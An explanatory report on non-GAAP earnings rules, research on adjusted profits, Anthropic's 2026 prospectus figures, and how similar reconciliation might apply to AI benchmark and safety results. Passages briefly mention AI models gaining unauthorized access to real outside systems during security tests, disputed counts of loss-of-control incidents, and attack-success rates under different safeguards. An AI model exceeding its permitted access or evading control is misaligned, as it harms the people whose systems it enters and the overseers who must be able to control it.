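Regulation G covers almost any public statement by a company that reports to the SEC, including speeches and investor presentations. A company that gives a non-GAAP figure must also present the most directly comparable GAAP measure and a reconciliation to it (SEC, 2007). An executive who mentions the figure aloud can put the reconciliation on the company's website and tell listeners where to find it. Regulation G also bans a non-GAAP figure that is misleading in context, even if the reconciliation is correct. Deloitte's *Overview and History of the SEC’s Guidance on Non-GAAP Measures and Metrics* notes that this gave the SEC a basis for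 enforcement separate from the general law on fraud.

Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the contents of formal filings, sets stricter conditions for documents such as annual reports and prospectuses. Some of these conditions also apply to earnings releases.

| Requirement | Other public statements | Earnings releases | Formal filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest GAAP figure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
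| Reconciliation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GAAP figure at least as prominent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons why the measure is useful | No | Yes | Yes |
| List of prohibited adjustments | No | No | Yes |

Under the prominence rule, a company cannot put its adjusted profit in a headline and report its GAAP loss only several pages later. The company must also say why the measure helps investors and, if it matters, what else management uses it for.

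The best-known rule bars a company from removing a cost from a performance measure as "non-recurring, infrequent or unusual" if the company had a similar cost in the past two years or is reasonably likely to have another within two years. A company also may not put non-GAAP measures in its audited financial statements or give them names that readers could easily confuse with GAAP terms.

The SEC requires every company to start from the same measure of profit and show how it calculated its own figure from it, but lets management decide most of what to exclude. The rules don't specify which figure a company should prefer.

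### An invented reconciliation

Suppose a software company has a GAAP loss of $20 million and wants to report an adjusted profit. Its reconciliation might look like this, ignoring tax:

| Step (invented figures) | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| GAAP net loss | −$20 million | −$20 million |
| Add back pay in shares | +$15 million | −$5 million |
| Add back restructuring | +$10 million | +$5 million |
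| Add back legal costs | +$8 million | +$13 million |
| **Adjusted profit** | | **$13 million** |

Restructuring is the easiest addition to defend if the company closed one office and has no plans to close others. An investor forecasting next year's profit should then ignore most of the $10 million. But if the company has restructured in each of the past four years, the cost is a regular business expense.

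Whether the company has good reason to exclude legal costs from its own profit figure depends on the dispute. One large lawsuit over a building it sold long ago has little to do with its software business. But a company that regularly fights its customers or competitors in court will probably have similar bills next year. It also pays them in cash, so it cannot argue that no money left the business.

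Companies exclude pay in shares from their own profit figures more often than they can justify on economic grounds. Employees accept the shares instead of wages, so a company that stopped issuing them would have to pay more in cash or lose staff. Each new share also reduces the existing owners' stake. Companies usually argue that the expense uses no cash, and that its size depends on share prices and valuation methods that have little to do with the year's trading. Both points are true, and the exclusion is reasonable in a forecast of cash, but it is hard to defend in a measure of whether the business covers its costs.

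An investor who accepts the restructuring and legal additions but rejects the one for pay in shares can quickly use the table to calculate a loss of $2 million. She could not do so if the company had published only the $13 million figure, or had combined all three costs in a single line called "other adjustments".

The table leaves out any item that the company should have removed from its adjusted profit but did not. If the company had also made $6 million from selling a warehouse, a consistent policy on one-time items would remove that gain too and cut adjusted profit to $7 million. If the company left the gain in, the reconciliation would not list it, even though the $20 million loss would include it. Trump Hotels could have published the same kind of table, with one line for the $81.4 million charge.

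### How the guidance changed

The SEC's staff has changed its reading of the rules several times without changing much of the text. In 2003 it published answers to 33 questions that were so strict that many companies kept non-GAAP figures out of their formal filings but still used them in press releases. Readers of the two documents therefore got different accounts of the same quarter, which was a version of the problem the SEC had set out to solve.

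In 2010 the staff replaced those answers with looser guidance. According to Deloitte, an important clarification was that the ban on removing "non-recurring" items depends on how a company labels an item, not on the nature of the item. A company that restructures every year can therefore exclude the cost every year, as long as it does not call the cost non-recurring. The change made it easier to include the figures in filings, but it also meant the ban restricted how companies described exclusions more than what they could exclude.

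By late 2015 SEC officials were worried again, because companies were using non-GAAP figures more often and more prominently, and the gap between GAAP and non-GAAP profit had grown. In May 2016 the SEC staff issued new guidance with examples of undue prominence, such as putting the adjusted figure first or calling it "record performance" without describing the GAAP result equally prominently. The staff also warned that a measure could mislead if it left out normal, recurring cash expenses, or if it removed one-time charges but kept one-time gains from the same period. The Trump Hotels press release had done almost exactly the latter. Dykema's *No, No, Non-GAAP*, a law firm's note to clients, called the guidance a significant shift in the staff's views, although it did not formally change the rules.

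In December 2022, SEC staff added that an expense that occurs at irregular intervals can still count as recurring, and that some adjustments are misleading however fully a company explains them. One such adjustment is replacing the standard rules for recording revenue with the company's own, so that a year's subscription counts in full on the day of sale.

In 2018 the home-security company ADT paid $100,000 to settle SEC charges that it had given adjusted figures more prominence than GAAP net income or loss in two earnings releases. The SEC did not need to show that any number was false or that the GAAP figures were missing. The penalty was tiny for a company with annual revenue of more than $4 billion, so any deterrent effect must have come mainly from publicity and legal bills.

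The second case concerned which expenses a company left out of its adjusted profit. DXC Technology, an IT services company, excluded the costs of mergers and related integration work. The SEC alleged that between 2018 and early 2020 the company had put tens of millions of dollars of other expenses into this category, which raised its adjusted profit. The SEC blamed weak internal controls, including the lack of a proper policy on which expenses belonged there. DXC paid $8 million in 2023 without admitting or denying the findings. Its reconciliations added up, so investors could not have found the alleged misclassification by checking the sums.

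### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published a prospectus on October 26, 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public, and updated it twice in November. The prospectus shows how widely a company's true profit figures can differ. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and an adjusted operating profit of about $1.6 billion.

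Most of the net loss has little to do with running the business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that $72.4 billion of it, or about 90%, came from a rise in the value of Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If a company borrows $100 with a note that converts into ten shares, and the share price rises from $10 to $50, the note is then worth about $500. A company that values the note at its current worth on its balance sheet has to record a $400 loss.

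The loss was large because investors thought Anthropic had become much more valuable. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put "loss" in quotation marks for this reason and pointed out that the notes had in effect already been converted. He is right about the business, but the charge still measures a real cost to the other owners, because lenders were getting shares for far less than their new price.

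| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAAP revenue | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| GAAP net loss | $80.7 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Part of the net loss due to revaluation | $72.4 billion | $21.9 billion |
| GAAP operating loss | $0.69 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Adjusted operating profit | $1.62 billion | $2.46 billion |

The revaluation falls outside the operating result, so it does not explain the gap between the last two rows. Anthropic added back about $2.3 billion to get from its first-half operating loss to the adjusted profit. According to Nolan, the adjusted figure leaves out pay in shares and non-cash charitable contributions. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, starts instead from the $80 billion loss and removes the revaluation along with the other items, which gives the same adjusted profit but makes the adjustments look more dramatic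 than they are.

The third quarter is a better test of the exclusions because the two measures moved in opposite directions, so investors could truthfully be told either that operating profit had disappeared or that it had grown. Anthropic's GAAP operating result fell from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. Its adjusted operating profit rose by about a tenth, from about $2.2 billion (19% of revenue) to $2.46 billion (about 15%).

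Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that it spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching program. The donation charges make up about two-thirds of the $3.0 billion difference between the two results for the quarter.

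Excluding the donations is defensible if they come from an unusual burst of giving before the share sale. It is harder to defend if the program is a lasting benefit that helps Anthropic recruit, because the donations are then closer to pay. Anthropic deserves some credit for not adding back part of the $5.0 billion, which it could have done by arguing that the high price of short-term computing was temporary. That would have made the adjusted profit look far better, but computing is Anthropic's largest expense and the business cannot run without it.

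### Run-rate revenue

Anthropic also publishes a revenue figure of its own. Run-rate revenue estimates what a company would earn in a year if its recent sales continued unchanged. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, explains the calculation:

run-rate revenue = 13 × usage fees for the past 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees

Anthropic's run rate on October 31 was about $81 billion. Its GAAP revenue was $17.0 billion for the third quarter and about $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year. At the third-quarter rate, a full year's revenue would be about $68 billion. Most of the difference between that and the run rate comes from timing, since the company was growing fast and the run rate reflects October's sales.

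The formula magnifies changes in usage. An extra $100 million of usage fees in one 28-day period adds $100 million to revenue but $1.3 billion to the run rate. Similarly, a holiday lull lowers the run rate by much more than it lowers revenue. Anthropic warns in the filing that the figure is not a forecast, that nobody has independently verified it, and that its growth will slow, perhaps sharply. The run rate can also include fees from customers whom the company later finds to be breaking its usage policies. Nolan reports that such customers brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of revenue this year. The same share of the run rate would be $4 billion to $6 billion.

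Companies usually treat a run rate as an operating metric, not a non-GAAP measure, so they do not have to reconcile it with a GAAP figure. The SEC issued separate guidance on operating metrics in 2020. It expects a company to define the metric, explain how it is calculated and why it matters to investors, and disclose any important change in the method. Anthropic also gives investors a "compute efficiency" ratio, which was 2.08 in the second quarter, meaning $2.08 of revenue for each dollar of computing costs.

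Regulation G did not apply to Anthropic's public statements before the share sale, because the company did not yet report to the SEC. Its registration took effect on November 18, the day it priced its shares (Anthropic, 2026). If an executive now mentions an adjusted profit in an interview, the company must also provide a GAAP figure and a reconciliation, but Regulation G does not require this for a benchmark score.

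### Capability and safety claims in a prospectus

Non-GAAP measures are by definition financial figures, so the SEC's rules on them don't cover a model's test scores. No SEC rule requires a company to present a test score beside a standard one, give a less flattering score equal prominence, or show how the two scores are related. The SEC's 2020 guidance on metrics comes closest. It could apply if a company presented a benchmark score as a key measure of its business, and would then ask the company to define the score and explain how it was calculated, but not to report a second score.

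In a safety disclosure in its November 2 update, Anthropic warned that its internal estimates "indicate that we may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI, according to Rijo. Meeting that definition could trigger extra safety rules under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The warning may matter more to the company's future than one quarter's donations, but it includes neither the estimates nor the method behind them. Investors can recalculate the adjusted profit with the donations deducted, but they have no similar way to check how soon Anthropic might meet the definition.

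Capability and safety claims still carry legal risk. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue over an important false or misleading statement anywhere in the prospectus, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. This gives a company a strong reason to disclose bad news. Anthropic, for example, reported that its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. The threat of a lawsuit does less to make such disclosures comparable, because a company can protect itself with a general warning that contains no figures. The SEC also does not check the claims in advance. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has passed judgment on the document's accuracy.

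Two commentators thought the prospectus played down the danger to people other than investors. Mowshowitz complained that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated making AI behave as intended mostly as an ordinary business matter. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argued that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. The prospectus focuses on investors partly because securities law bases disclosure on what would matter to someone buying shares. A risk that falls mainly on other people belongs in a prospectus only so far as it could also hurt the company.

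### IFRS 18 and the SEC's review

Most large economies outside the United States use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) instead of GAAP. A new standard, IFRS 18, requires companies to include some of their own profit figures in the audited accounts, which the SEC's Item 10(e) prohibits. IFRS 18 applies to financial years that begin on or after January 1, 2027.

The standard calls these figures management-defined performance measures. A measure qualifies if it is a subtotal of income and expenses, the company uses it in public communications outside its accounts, and it conveys management's view of how the whole company performed. The company must list all such measures in a single note and, for each one:

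- explain what it is meant to show and how the company calculates it;
- reconcile it with the nearest standard total or subtotal;
- give the effect of each adjustment on tax and on the share of profit that belongs to outside owners of subsidiaries;
- explain any change in the measure and its reasons for making it.

Because the note is part of the accounts, auditors have to examine it. They check that the company followed its own definition and that the amounts are right, which might have caught the errors alleged at DXC. They do not judge whether the definition is sensible. An auditor who thought pay in shares was a real cost could still approve the $13 million profit in the invented example, provided the note described the exclusion accurately.

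IFRS 18 also defines operating profit, a figure to which companies can reconcile their own profit measures, and requires every company to report it. International rules had never defined it. When the International Accounting Standards Board looked at 100 companies, more than 60 reported an operating profit, and they calculated it in at least nine ways. Before the new standard, a reconciliation to operating profit would have linked two figures that the company had defined itself.

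The note covers only subtotals of income and expenses, so it leaves out free cash flow, customer numbers and growth rates. It also leaves out measures that executives mention only in speech or on social media. Anthropic reports under US GAAP, so IFRS 18 does not apply to it. If it did, the audited note would include the adjusted operating profit but not the $81 billion run rate.

In January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, opened a review of Regulation S-K and asked the public how to cut disclosures that do not matter to investors. Item 10(e) is part of that regulation, so the SEC could relax the rules on prominence, reasons for use and prohibited adjustments after the usual public consultation. It cannot abolish the reconciliation requirement on its own, because Congress imposed it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

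## What studies of non-GAAP earnings found

The reconciliation that Regulation G requires shows investors which costs a company left out of its own profit figure, but not why. Accounting researchers have spent more than 20 years trying to infer companies' motives. They mostly study how companies chose figures that are accurate, whereas Epoch AI's check of eight developers' science scores tested whether the published figures were accurate.

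A company may exclude a cost to inform investors, because the cost reveals little about future profits, or to make the business look healthier than it is. Both motives usually produce the same figure, because most one-time items are losses. (GAAP makes companies record many likely losses early but wait to record gains.) If a company closes a factory, an honest manager and an opportunistic one will both want to leave out the cost.

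### How researchers infer a motive

If an excluded cost is really a one-time event, it should not predict lower profits later. To check this, researchers take thousands of quarterly results and estimate an equation like this one:

operating profit over the next year = a + b × non-GAAP profit this quarter + c × exclusions this quarter + other factors

Researchers enter excluded costs as negative amounts. If the costs are unrelated to later profits, c is about 0. If the same costs recur in full every quarter, c is about 4, because the left side of the equation covers four quarters. Researchers call c the persistence of the exclusions and treat a high value as a sign of poor quality.

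An honest company can do badly on this test if it openly excludes pay in shares, which recurs every quarter, to show something closer to its cash flow. Researchers therefore often repeat the calculation with future cash flow, which a non-cash cost should not affect. Exclusions may also predict poor profits only because the company is struggling. An opportunistic company can do well if it removes a genuine one-time cost but keeps a one-time gain, as Trump Hotels did.

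Other studies look at whether exclusions let a company meet a forecast it would otherwise have missed. Suppose analysts forecast a profit of 50 cents per share. The company earned 48 cents by the analysts' method, but it also excludes 3 cents of stock-based pay and announces 51 cents. Meeting the forecast is an obvious motive for that exclusion, but a company that excludes the same 3 cents every quarter will sometimes meet the forecast this way by chance, and its managers may understand the cost better than the analysts do. This test also misses opportunistic companies that would have beaten the forecast anyway, or that fell short even after their exclusions.

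How a company treats one-time gains is better evidence of its motives, because excluding a gain lowers the reported profit. A company that wants to inform investors will still exclude the gain, while one that wants to look more profitable will leave it in. But this inference can be wrong. A company that never publishes adjusted figures will leave the gain in without meaning to mislead anyone, and one that wants investors to expect less next year may exclude a gain for selfish reasons.

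### The early studies

Bradshaw and Sloan (2002) compared GAAP profits with the adjusted figures that analysts track, using data from the 1980s and 1990s. The gap between the two had grown, and share prices seemed to follow the adjusted figures more closely. Bhattacharya, Black and colleagues (2003) collected the adjusted figures that companies themselves reported in 1,149 press releases from 1998 to 2000. These figures were a better guide to later profits than GAAP operating profit, and investors appeared to find them more informative.

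Doyle, Lundholm and Soliman (2003) divided the costs that companies left out of non-GAAP earnings into special items, such as merger costs and losses on assets, and other exclusions, such as depreciation and pay in shares. The exclusions predicted later operating profits, which means that many of the costs were not one-time events. They also predicted later share returns, which suggests that investors had not fully allowed for them.

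These findings are compatible. An adjusted profit can predict the future better than GAAP profit does and still leave out costs that matter.

Many early studies used analysts' adjusted figures as a substitute for the companies' own. Bentley, Christensen and colleagues built a large collection of managers' figures to compare with the analysts' in *Disentangling Managers’ and Analysts’ Non-GAAP Reporting* (2018). Between 2003 and 2012, analysts had no adjusted figure in about 17% of the cases where managers published one, and managers had none in about 23% of the cases where analysts did. The managers' figures that analysts ignored tended to be more aggressive, so studies based on analysts' data probably made companies look more careful than they were.

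### Gains and losses at the same companies

The best attempt to separate the motives is *The Disclosure of Non-GAAP Earnings Information in the Presence of Transitory Gains*, by Curtis, McVay and Whipple (2014). They read the press releases for 1,920 quarterly results from 2004 to 2009 in which a company had a one-time gain of at least one cent per share.

The researchers counted a release as clear if it mentioned the gain within ten sentences of the GAAP figure and gave either profit per share without the gain or the gain's effect per share. For example, the technology company Therma-Wave announced a profit of 7 cents per share and immediately added that this included a gain of about 23 cents, so readers could see that it would otherwise have lost about 16 cents. The building-products company LP also disclosed the effect of a gain, but only at the bottom of the third page.

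About 47% of the releases were clear. After a clear release, share prices did not react to the gain. After an unclear one, prices rose with the gain and then slipped when the company filed its formal report, on average about two weeks later. Yet about 90% of the releases gave the gain in dollars, so a diligent investor could usually have worked out its effect. Where and in what form a company presented the information apparently affected share prices, even when the information was public.

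An unclear release might reflect a company's general policy, so Curtis and colleagues also looked at how the same companies treated losses. They found 202 cases in which a company had a gain and a loss of similar size within a year of each other.

| What the company made clear | Share of cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both the gain and the loss | 37.6% | Wants to inform |
| Only the loss | 27.7% | Opportunistic |
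| Neither | 25.2% | Has a policy against adjusted figures |
| Only the gain | 9.9% | Cautious, or lowering expectations |

Researchers who looked only at losses could not have distinguished the companies in the first row from those in the second. About 42% of the companies that made the loss clear did not make the gain clear.

Even so, 27.7% is probably too high an estimate of opportunism. Some companies are inconsistent out of carelessness, which should hide losses about as often as gains. If the 9.9% in the last row are mostly careless, about as many companies in the "opportunistic" group probably are too, which leaves about 18%. The sample is also small, so either estimate could be off by several percentage points.

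In the same paper, companies that needed the gain to meet analysts' forecasts were no more likely than others to obscure it, which counts against a simple story of manipulation. They issued 27.7% of the clear releases and 25.8% of the unclear ones, a difference chance could easily explain.

### Companies that turn a loss into a profit

Leung and Veenman (2018) found that companies reporting an adjusted profit alongside a GAAP loss went on to perform better than other loss-making companies. Their adjusted figures were therefore informative on average, although many researchers treat companies that report this combination as suspicious.

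This makes sense because a large GAAP loss often comes from an unusual charge, such as the revaluation of Anthropic's convertible notes, that does little to predict the following year's results. The finding is an average, so it doesn't show that any particular company acted in good faith. But it does mean that turning a GAAP loss into a non-GAAP profit is weak evidence of bad faith unless the excluded items are also examined.

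### What followed Regulation G

Companies initially published fewer adjusted figures after Congress and the SEC intervened in 2002 and 2003, but the drop was modest. According to the literature review in *Market reaction to Non-GAAP Earnings around SEC regulation*, about 60% of the companies that had been publishing such figures continued as before. Heflin and Hsu (2008) found that the gap between GAAP and adjusted profits shrank, and that adjusted profits became slightly less likely to just meet or narrowly beat forecasts.

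Kolev, Marquardt and McVay (2008) found that the quality of exclusions also improved on average. Companies that stopped publishing adjusted figures had tended to have the worst exclusions, and the remaining companies' "other exclusions" became less persistent. But special items became more persistent, apparently because some companies had moved recurring costs into them, even though investors expect special items to be one-time events. The SEC later alleged much the same at DXC Technology.

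The reconciliation requirement may have encouraged this, because once a company has to list each exclusion, readers can see that "depreciation" is a recurring cost, while "restructuring" sounds temporary.

*Has the Regulation of Non-GAAP Disclosures Influenced Managers' Use of Aggressive Earnings Exclusions?* (Black, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) followed companies for longer and used the companies' own figures. The researchers searched more than 100,000 press releases from 1998 to 2006 and ended up with 8,136 quarterly results, about a third of them from before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002.

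| Sign of aggressive reporting | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Company excluded recurring costs that analysts did not | 21.3% | 17.1% |
| Company met the forecast by its own figure but missed it by the analysts' | 4.9% | 4.3% |

The first fall is statistically significant and the second is not. Aggressive reporting therefore became somewhat less common but did not disappear.

The types of exclusion also changed, partly because of new accounting rules. In 2001, 62% of the adjusted figures excluded depreciation or amortization, which spreads the cost of an asset over several years. That share then fell sharply, but companies no longer had to amortize goodwill, the amount paid for an acquired business above the value of its identifiable assets, so many had less to exclude. Exclusions of pay in shares rose steeply after 2005, when a new rule required every company to count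 it as an expense. Black and colleagues found signs of opportunism in these exclusions even when they left out the period after the new rule.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement Regulation G caused. The rule applied to every US-listed company at once, so researchers had no similar companies outside the rule to compare them with. The economy was also recovering from a recession, and the Enron and WorldCom scandals had given companies other reasons for caution.

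Adjusted figures soon became more common again. Black and colleagues suggest that some managers saw the rule as a safe harbor, which let them publish an adjusted profit with less fear of the SEC as long as they followed its procedure.

### The looser guidance of 2010

After the SEC's staff relaxed its guidance in 2010, exclusions apparently improved again. Kyung (2014) found that recurring exclusions became less persistent and that companies were less likely to use exclusions to narrowly meet or beat a forecast. This may be because managers had more freedom to choose adjustments that better described their business.

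*Market reaction to Non-GAAP Earnings around SEC regulation* studied the 2003 rule and the 2010 guidance together, using nearly 80,000 quarterly results from 2000 to 2012, and found better exclusions after both. The SEC had tightened the rules in 2003 and loosened them in 2010, which makes it harder to credit the regulator for the improvement. The two changes may have worked for different reasons, or exclusions may have been improving for a decade regardless of what the SEC did. Later data favor the second explanation, because the persistence of exclusions generally fell from 2003 to 2011, then rose again while the looser guidance was still in force.

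### The 2016 crackdown and the latest evidence

*A Decade Later* (Ashby, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the record to 2023 with about 230,000 quarterly results. It covers the SEC's stricter 2016 guidance and the campaign of comment letters that followed, in which SEC staff asked companies to explain or change something in their filings.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly results with an adjusted figure from managers or analysts | 37% (2003–2012) | 55% (2013–2023) |
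| Share of those with a figure only from managers | 14% (2003–2012) | 5% (2013–2023) |
| Managers' figures that exclude one-time items | 56% (2003) | 72% (2023) |
| Managers' figures that exclude recurring items | 68% (2003) | 89% (2023) |
| Median size of recurring exclusions, per share | 6 cents (2013) | 13 cents (2023) |

Managers published fewer adjusted figures after the 2016 guidance, and this decline lasted, unlike the one after Regulation G. The share of quarterly results that include such a figure has settled at around 43%. Large companies publish most of these figures. In 2023, 58% of larger companies published an adjusted profit per share, compared with 20% of smaller ones.

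The effect on quality did not last as long. The persistence of exclusions was especially high in 2015 and 2016, fell noticeably after the campaign of comment letters, and has since returned to nearly its 2016 level. Some of the fall might have happened anyway, since unusually high values often drop back.

From 2013 to 2023, persistence was more than twice as high as in the previous decade. For operating profit, c was 0.64, so each dollar of excluded costs was associated with about 64 cents less operating profit over the following year. A one-dollar cost that recurred in full every quarter would have reduced it by about $4. For operating cash flow, c was 0.27, so non-cash costs such as share-based pay don't fully explain the persistence.

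The adjusted profits were still far more persistent than the exclusions. Their coefficient, b, was 2.84 for operating profit and 2.56 for cash flow, which were 4.4 and 9.4 times the figures for the exclusions. An investor who had to predict next year's profit from one number would therefore have good reason to start with the adjusted figure, but should deduct something for the excluded costs.

Ashby and colleagues read 550 announcements from across the period to see which costs companies were excluding. In the later years the most common exclusions were amortization (38.5%), restructuring (34.6%) and pay in shares (34.3%). More than a third of the announcements also had exclusions too unusual to fit a standard category. These make companies' adjusted profits harder to compare, even when every reconciliation is correct. The largest adjustments had moved away from irregular items, such as lawsuit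 settlements, toward recurring costs.

Non-GAAP figures that only managers publish have become less common, which seems like an improvement because they have usually had the worst exclusions. However, analysts have also become more willing to exclude recurring costs, which may partly explain why they agree with managers more often. If so, their agreement protects investors less than it used to.

### How investors use the two figures

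The rise in recurring exclusions would be alarming if investors looked only at adjusted profits. Christensen, Lewis-Western and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really know what we think we know about investors’ reliance*, argue that researchers misread the statistics behind the long-held view that investors mostly do. More than 250 papers have cited the early finding that investors respond more to adjusted profit than to GAAP profit.

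The early studies estimated an equation of this kind, in which a surprise is the difference between the announced profit and the profit investors expected:

share price reaction = p × GAAP surprise + q × non-GAAP surprise

They found that q was larger than p and concluded that investors cared more about the non-GAAP figure. But q measures what happens when non-GAAP profit rises and GAAP profit stays the same. Because the two figures differ only by the exclusions, this is possible only if the company excludes more costs or fewer gains.

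| Event | GAAP profit | Non-GAAP profit | Reaction per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected income that the company excludes | Rises | Unchanged | p |
| Unexpected income that the company includes | Rises | Rises | p + q |
| The company excludes an extra dollar of costs | Unchanged | Rises | q |

An extra dollar of ordinary sales raises both GAAP and adjusted profit, so researchers cannot tell how much of investors' reaction is to each figure. They cannot avoid this by studying companies that publish only adjusted profit, because the SEC requires the GAAP figure as well.

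Using data from 2003 to 2020, Christensen and colleagues found that investors reacted strongly to income that companies included in non-GAAP earnings and very weakly to income that they excluded. For 81% of companies, investors responded about equally to a dollar of extra included income and a dollar of extra exclusions. They responded significantly more to the included income for 12.3% of companies and significantly less for 6.7%. In 2009, 2010, 2016 and 2018, investors responded significantly less to extra exclusions than to included income, perhaps because they trusted managers less in difficult times.

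The reanalysis is convincing on the narrow point that investors have not replaced GAAP profit with adjusted profit. It is less reassuring about the exclusions, because if investors barely react to an excluded cost, they are mostly accepting the company's judgment that it does not matter. That is reasonable when the cost is one-time, but the evidence from 2013 to 2023 suggests that excluded costs now matter more than they used to.

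Misleading figures can also affect how a company spends its money. A manager who can exclude the costs of a bad acquisition has less reason to avoid it. In *Non GAAP Reporting and Investment*, McClure and Zakolyukina modeled a manager who decides both how much to invest and what to exclude, and investors who take the manager's incentives into account. They fitted the model to data and estimated that the ability to distort adjusted profits costs the average company just under 1% of its value.

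The estimate depends on the model's assumptions about what managers want and how well investors detect when managers are misleading them. In the same model, an honest adjusted figure improves investment by removing one-time items. Banning adjusted profits would lose that benefit, so the estimate does not mean that a ban would make companies 1% more valuable.

### One profit for investors and another for executive pay

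Companies also use adjusted profits to set executives' pay. They explain the pay in a proxy statement, which shareholders receive before voting at the annual meeting. According to CFO, a publication for finance executives, a review of S&P 500 companies found that adjusted earnings or cash flow determined at least 40% of chief executives' annual cash bonuses, long-term stock awards or both.

The adjusted profit in the proxy statement often differs from the one in the earnings announcement, and there can be a good reason. Suppose a chief executive buys a competitor and the company spends $50 million combining the two businesses. Investors who want to predict next year's profit should largely ignore the $50 million if the company plans no more acquisitions. But the board may want to count it, because the chief executive chose to make the purchase. Conversely, the board may exclude an exchange-rate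 loss that no executive could have prevented.

The rules also differ, because the SEC exempts pay targets in proxy statements from Regulation G. A company has to explain how it calculates the figure from its accounts but doesn't need to provide a full reconciliation. An investor who finds adjusted earnings of $2.00 per share in the announcement and $2.20 in the proxy statement may not be able to explain the 20-cent difference.

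For *Comparing Non-GAAP EPS in Earnings Announcements and Proxy Statements* (2022), Black, Black and colleagues collected adjusted earnings per share by hand from both types of document. Of the accounting research, this study comes closest to testing whether an organization reports differently to different audiences.

They found that incentives to please the stock market were more closely associated with publishing an adjusted figure in the earnings announcement, and incentives related to executive pay with publishing one in the proxy statement. This pattern could reflect a wish to inform readers or to look good to them, because a company has reason to do both for the readers who matter most to it.

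Companies that published adjusted earnings per share in both documents were more likely to exclude one-time items, and the costs they excluded were less likely to recur. Their figures were less aggressive overall and more useful for valuing the company.

Using a figure for two purposes may discipline the company. An adjustment that helps the share price may look bad when it also raises the chief executive's bonus, and readers of either document can compare it with the other. But companies chose where to publish, so careful companies may be more likely to use both documents. If so, forcing a careless company to publish in both would improve its figures less than the study suggests. A company could also publish figures in both documents without using the same number in each. The result gives investors a reason to be more cautious about a figure that appears in only one document, but it does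 not prove that a rule requiring both would work.

In *Why Do Large Positive Non-GAAP Earnings Adjustments Predict Abnormally High CEO Pay?*, Guest, Kothari and Pozen (2023) found that S&P 500 companies whose adjusted profit was far above GAAP profit paid their chief executives more than other factors would predict. The excess was between 5% and 20% of total pay, or roughly $600,000 to $2.4 million, depending on how the researchers measured it. These companies also had lower GAAP profits and share returns than others, so better performance doesn't explain the extra pay.

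The excess pay appeared greatest where the chief executive had less influence. Guest and colleagues argue that less influential executives need a flattering profit figure to justify high pay, which powerful ones can get without justification. Honest companies' sensible exclusions unintentionally make everyone else's look normal. Shareholders, the media and the firms that advise shareholders on voting did not give special attention to the companies with large adjustments.

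This is consistent with the finding about companies that publish in both documents, because that finding concerns average quality and the excess pay occurs at the companies with the largest adjustments. It also does not show that most adjusted profits are a cover for high pay. Companies with small or negative adjustments did not appear to overpay, and Guest and colleagues think most executive pay probably rewards skill and performance. They spoke to board members but could not establish whether boards were helping to mislead investors or were also misled by managers.

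## What reconciliation and standard measures would do for AI results

The quality of companies' profit figures improved somewhat after the SEC began to require reconciliation, but selective exclusions continued. A similar rule for AI results might help a little. It would not have exposed every misleading AI score, because the scores were misleading for different reasons.

### The cases side by side

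| Case | Who received which figure | What differed | Disclosed? | Who found it | Rule that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Public: a rating of 1417. Customers: a version that ranked 32nd | Model version | Partly, as "experimental" | Users and LMArena | Reconciliation to the released version |
| o3 on FrontierMath | Public: over 25%. Customers: a model that scored about 10% | Model version, computing effort, problem set | Partly | Epoch AI | Equal prominence, plus a new test at release |
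| GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified | Public: 74.9% on 477 of 500 tasks | Task subset | Yes | OpenAI reported it | Standard measure |
| GPT-6 Astra on software flaws | Public: 2.4% and 92% | Safeguards | Yes | OpenAI reported it | None needed |
| Pieces | Hospitals: under one severe error in 100,000 | Possibly the definition of an error | Not in the advertised rate | Texas Attorney General, who disputed the rate | Standard format |
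| Workado | Customers: 98.3%. Readers of the students' results: 74.5% on non-academic text | Type of text | Not in the advertisements | FTC | Standard format |
| OpenAI's loss-of-control incidents | Investigators: more than 80. Public: 27 | Possibly the definition | No, California alleges | California Attorney General | Reconciliation of the two counts |
| Trump Hotels | Investors: a promoted profit of $0.63 per share and a GAAP loss of $3.04 | Charge left out, gain left in | Only the charge | Analysts | Consistent treatment of gains and losses |
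| Anthropic's third quarter | Investors: an adjusted profit of $2.46 billion and a GAAP operating loss of $0.57 billion | Mostly donations and pay in shares | Yes | Anthropic reported it | Existing rules |

Outsiders found several of these differences because they could try the product or read someone else's test results. The table leaves out every case that nobody could check, so it is a poor guide to how often developers give different figures to different readers.

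The OpenAI incident count is the only AI case here in which a government allegedly received a higher number than the public did. The allegation is unproven and concerns incidents rather than test scores. Developers may be giving regulators and the public consistent scores, or the differences may be in reports the public cannot read.

### Reconciling two attack rates

Suppose a developer tells the public that 1% of attacks on its model succeed and tells a regulator that 70% do. The public figure is for one attempt with safeguards on, while the regulator's is for ten attempts with safeguards off. The developer also has results for ten attempts with safeguards on and for one attempt with safeguards off.

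| Attack-success rate (invented figures) | Safeguards on | Safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1% | 20% |
| Ten attempts | 8% | 70% |

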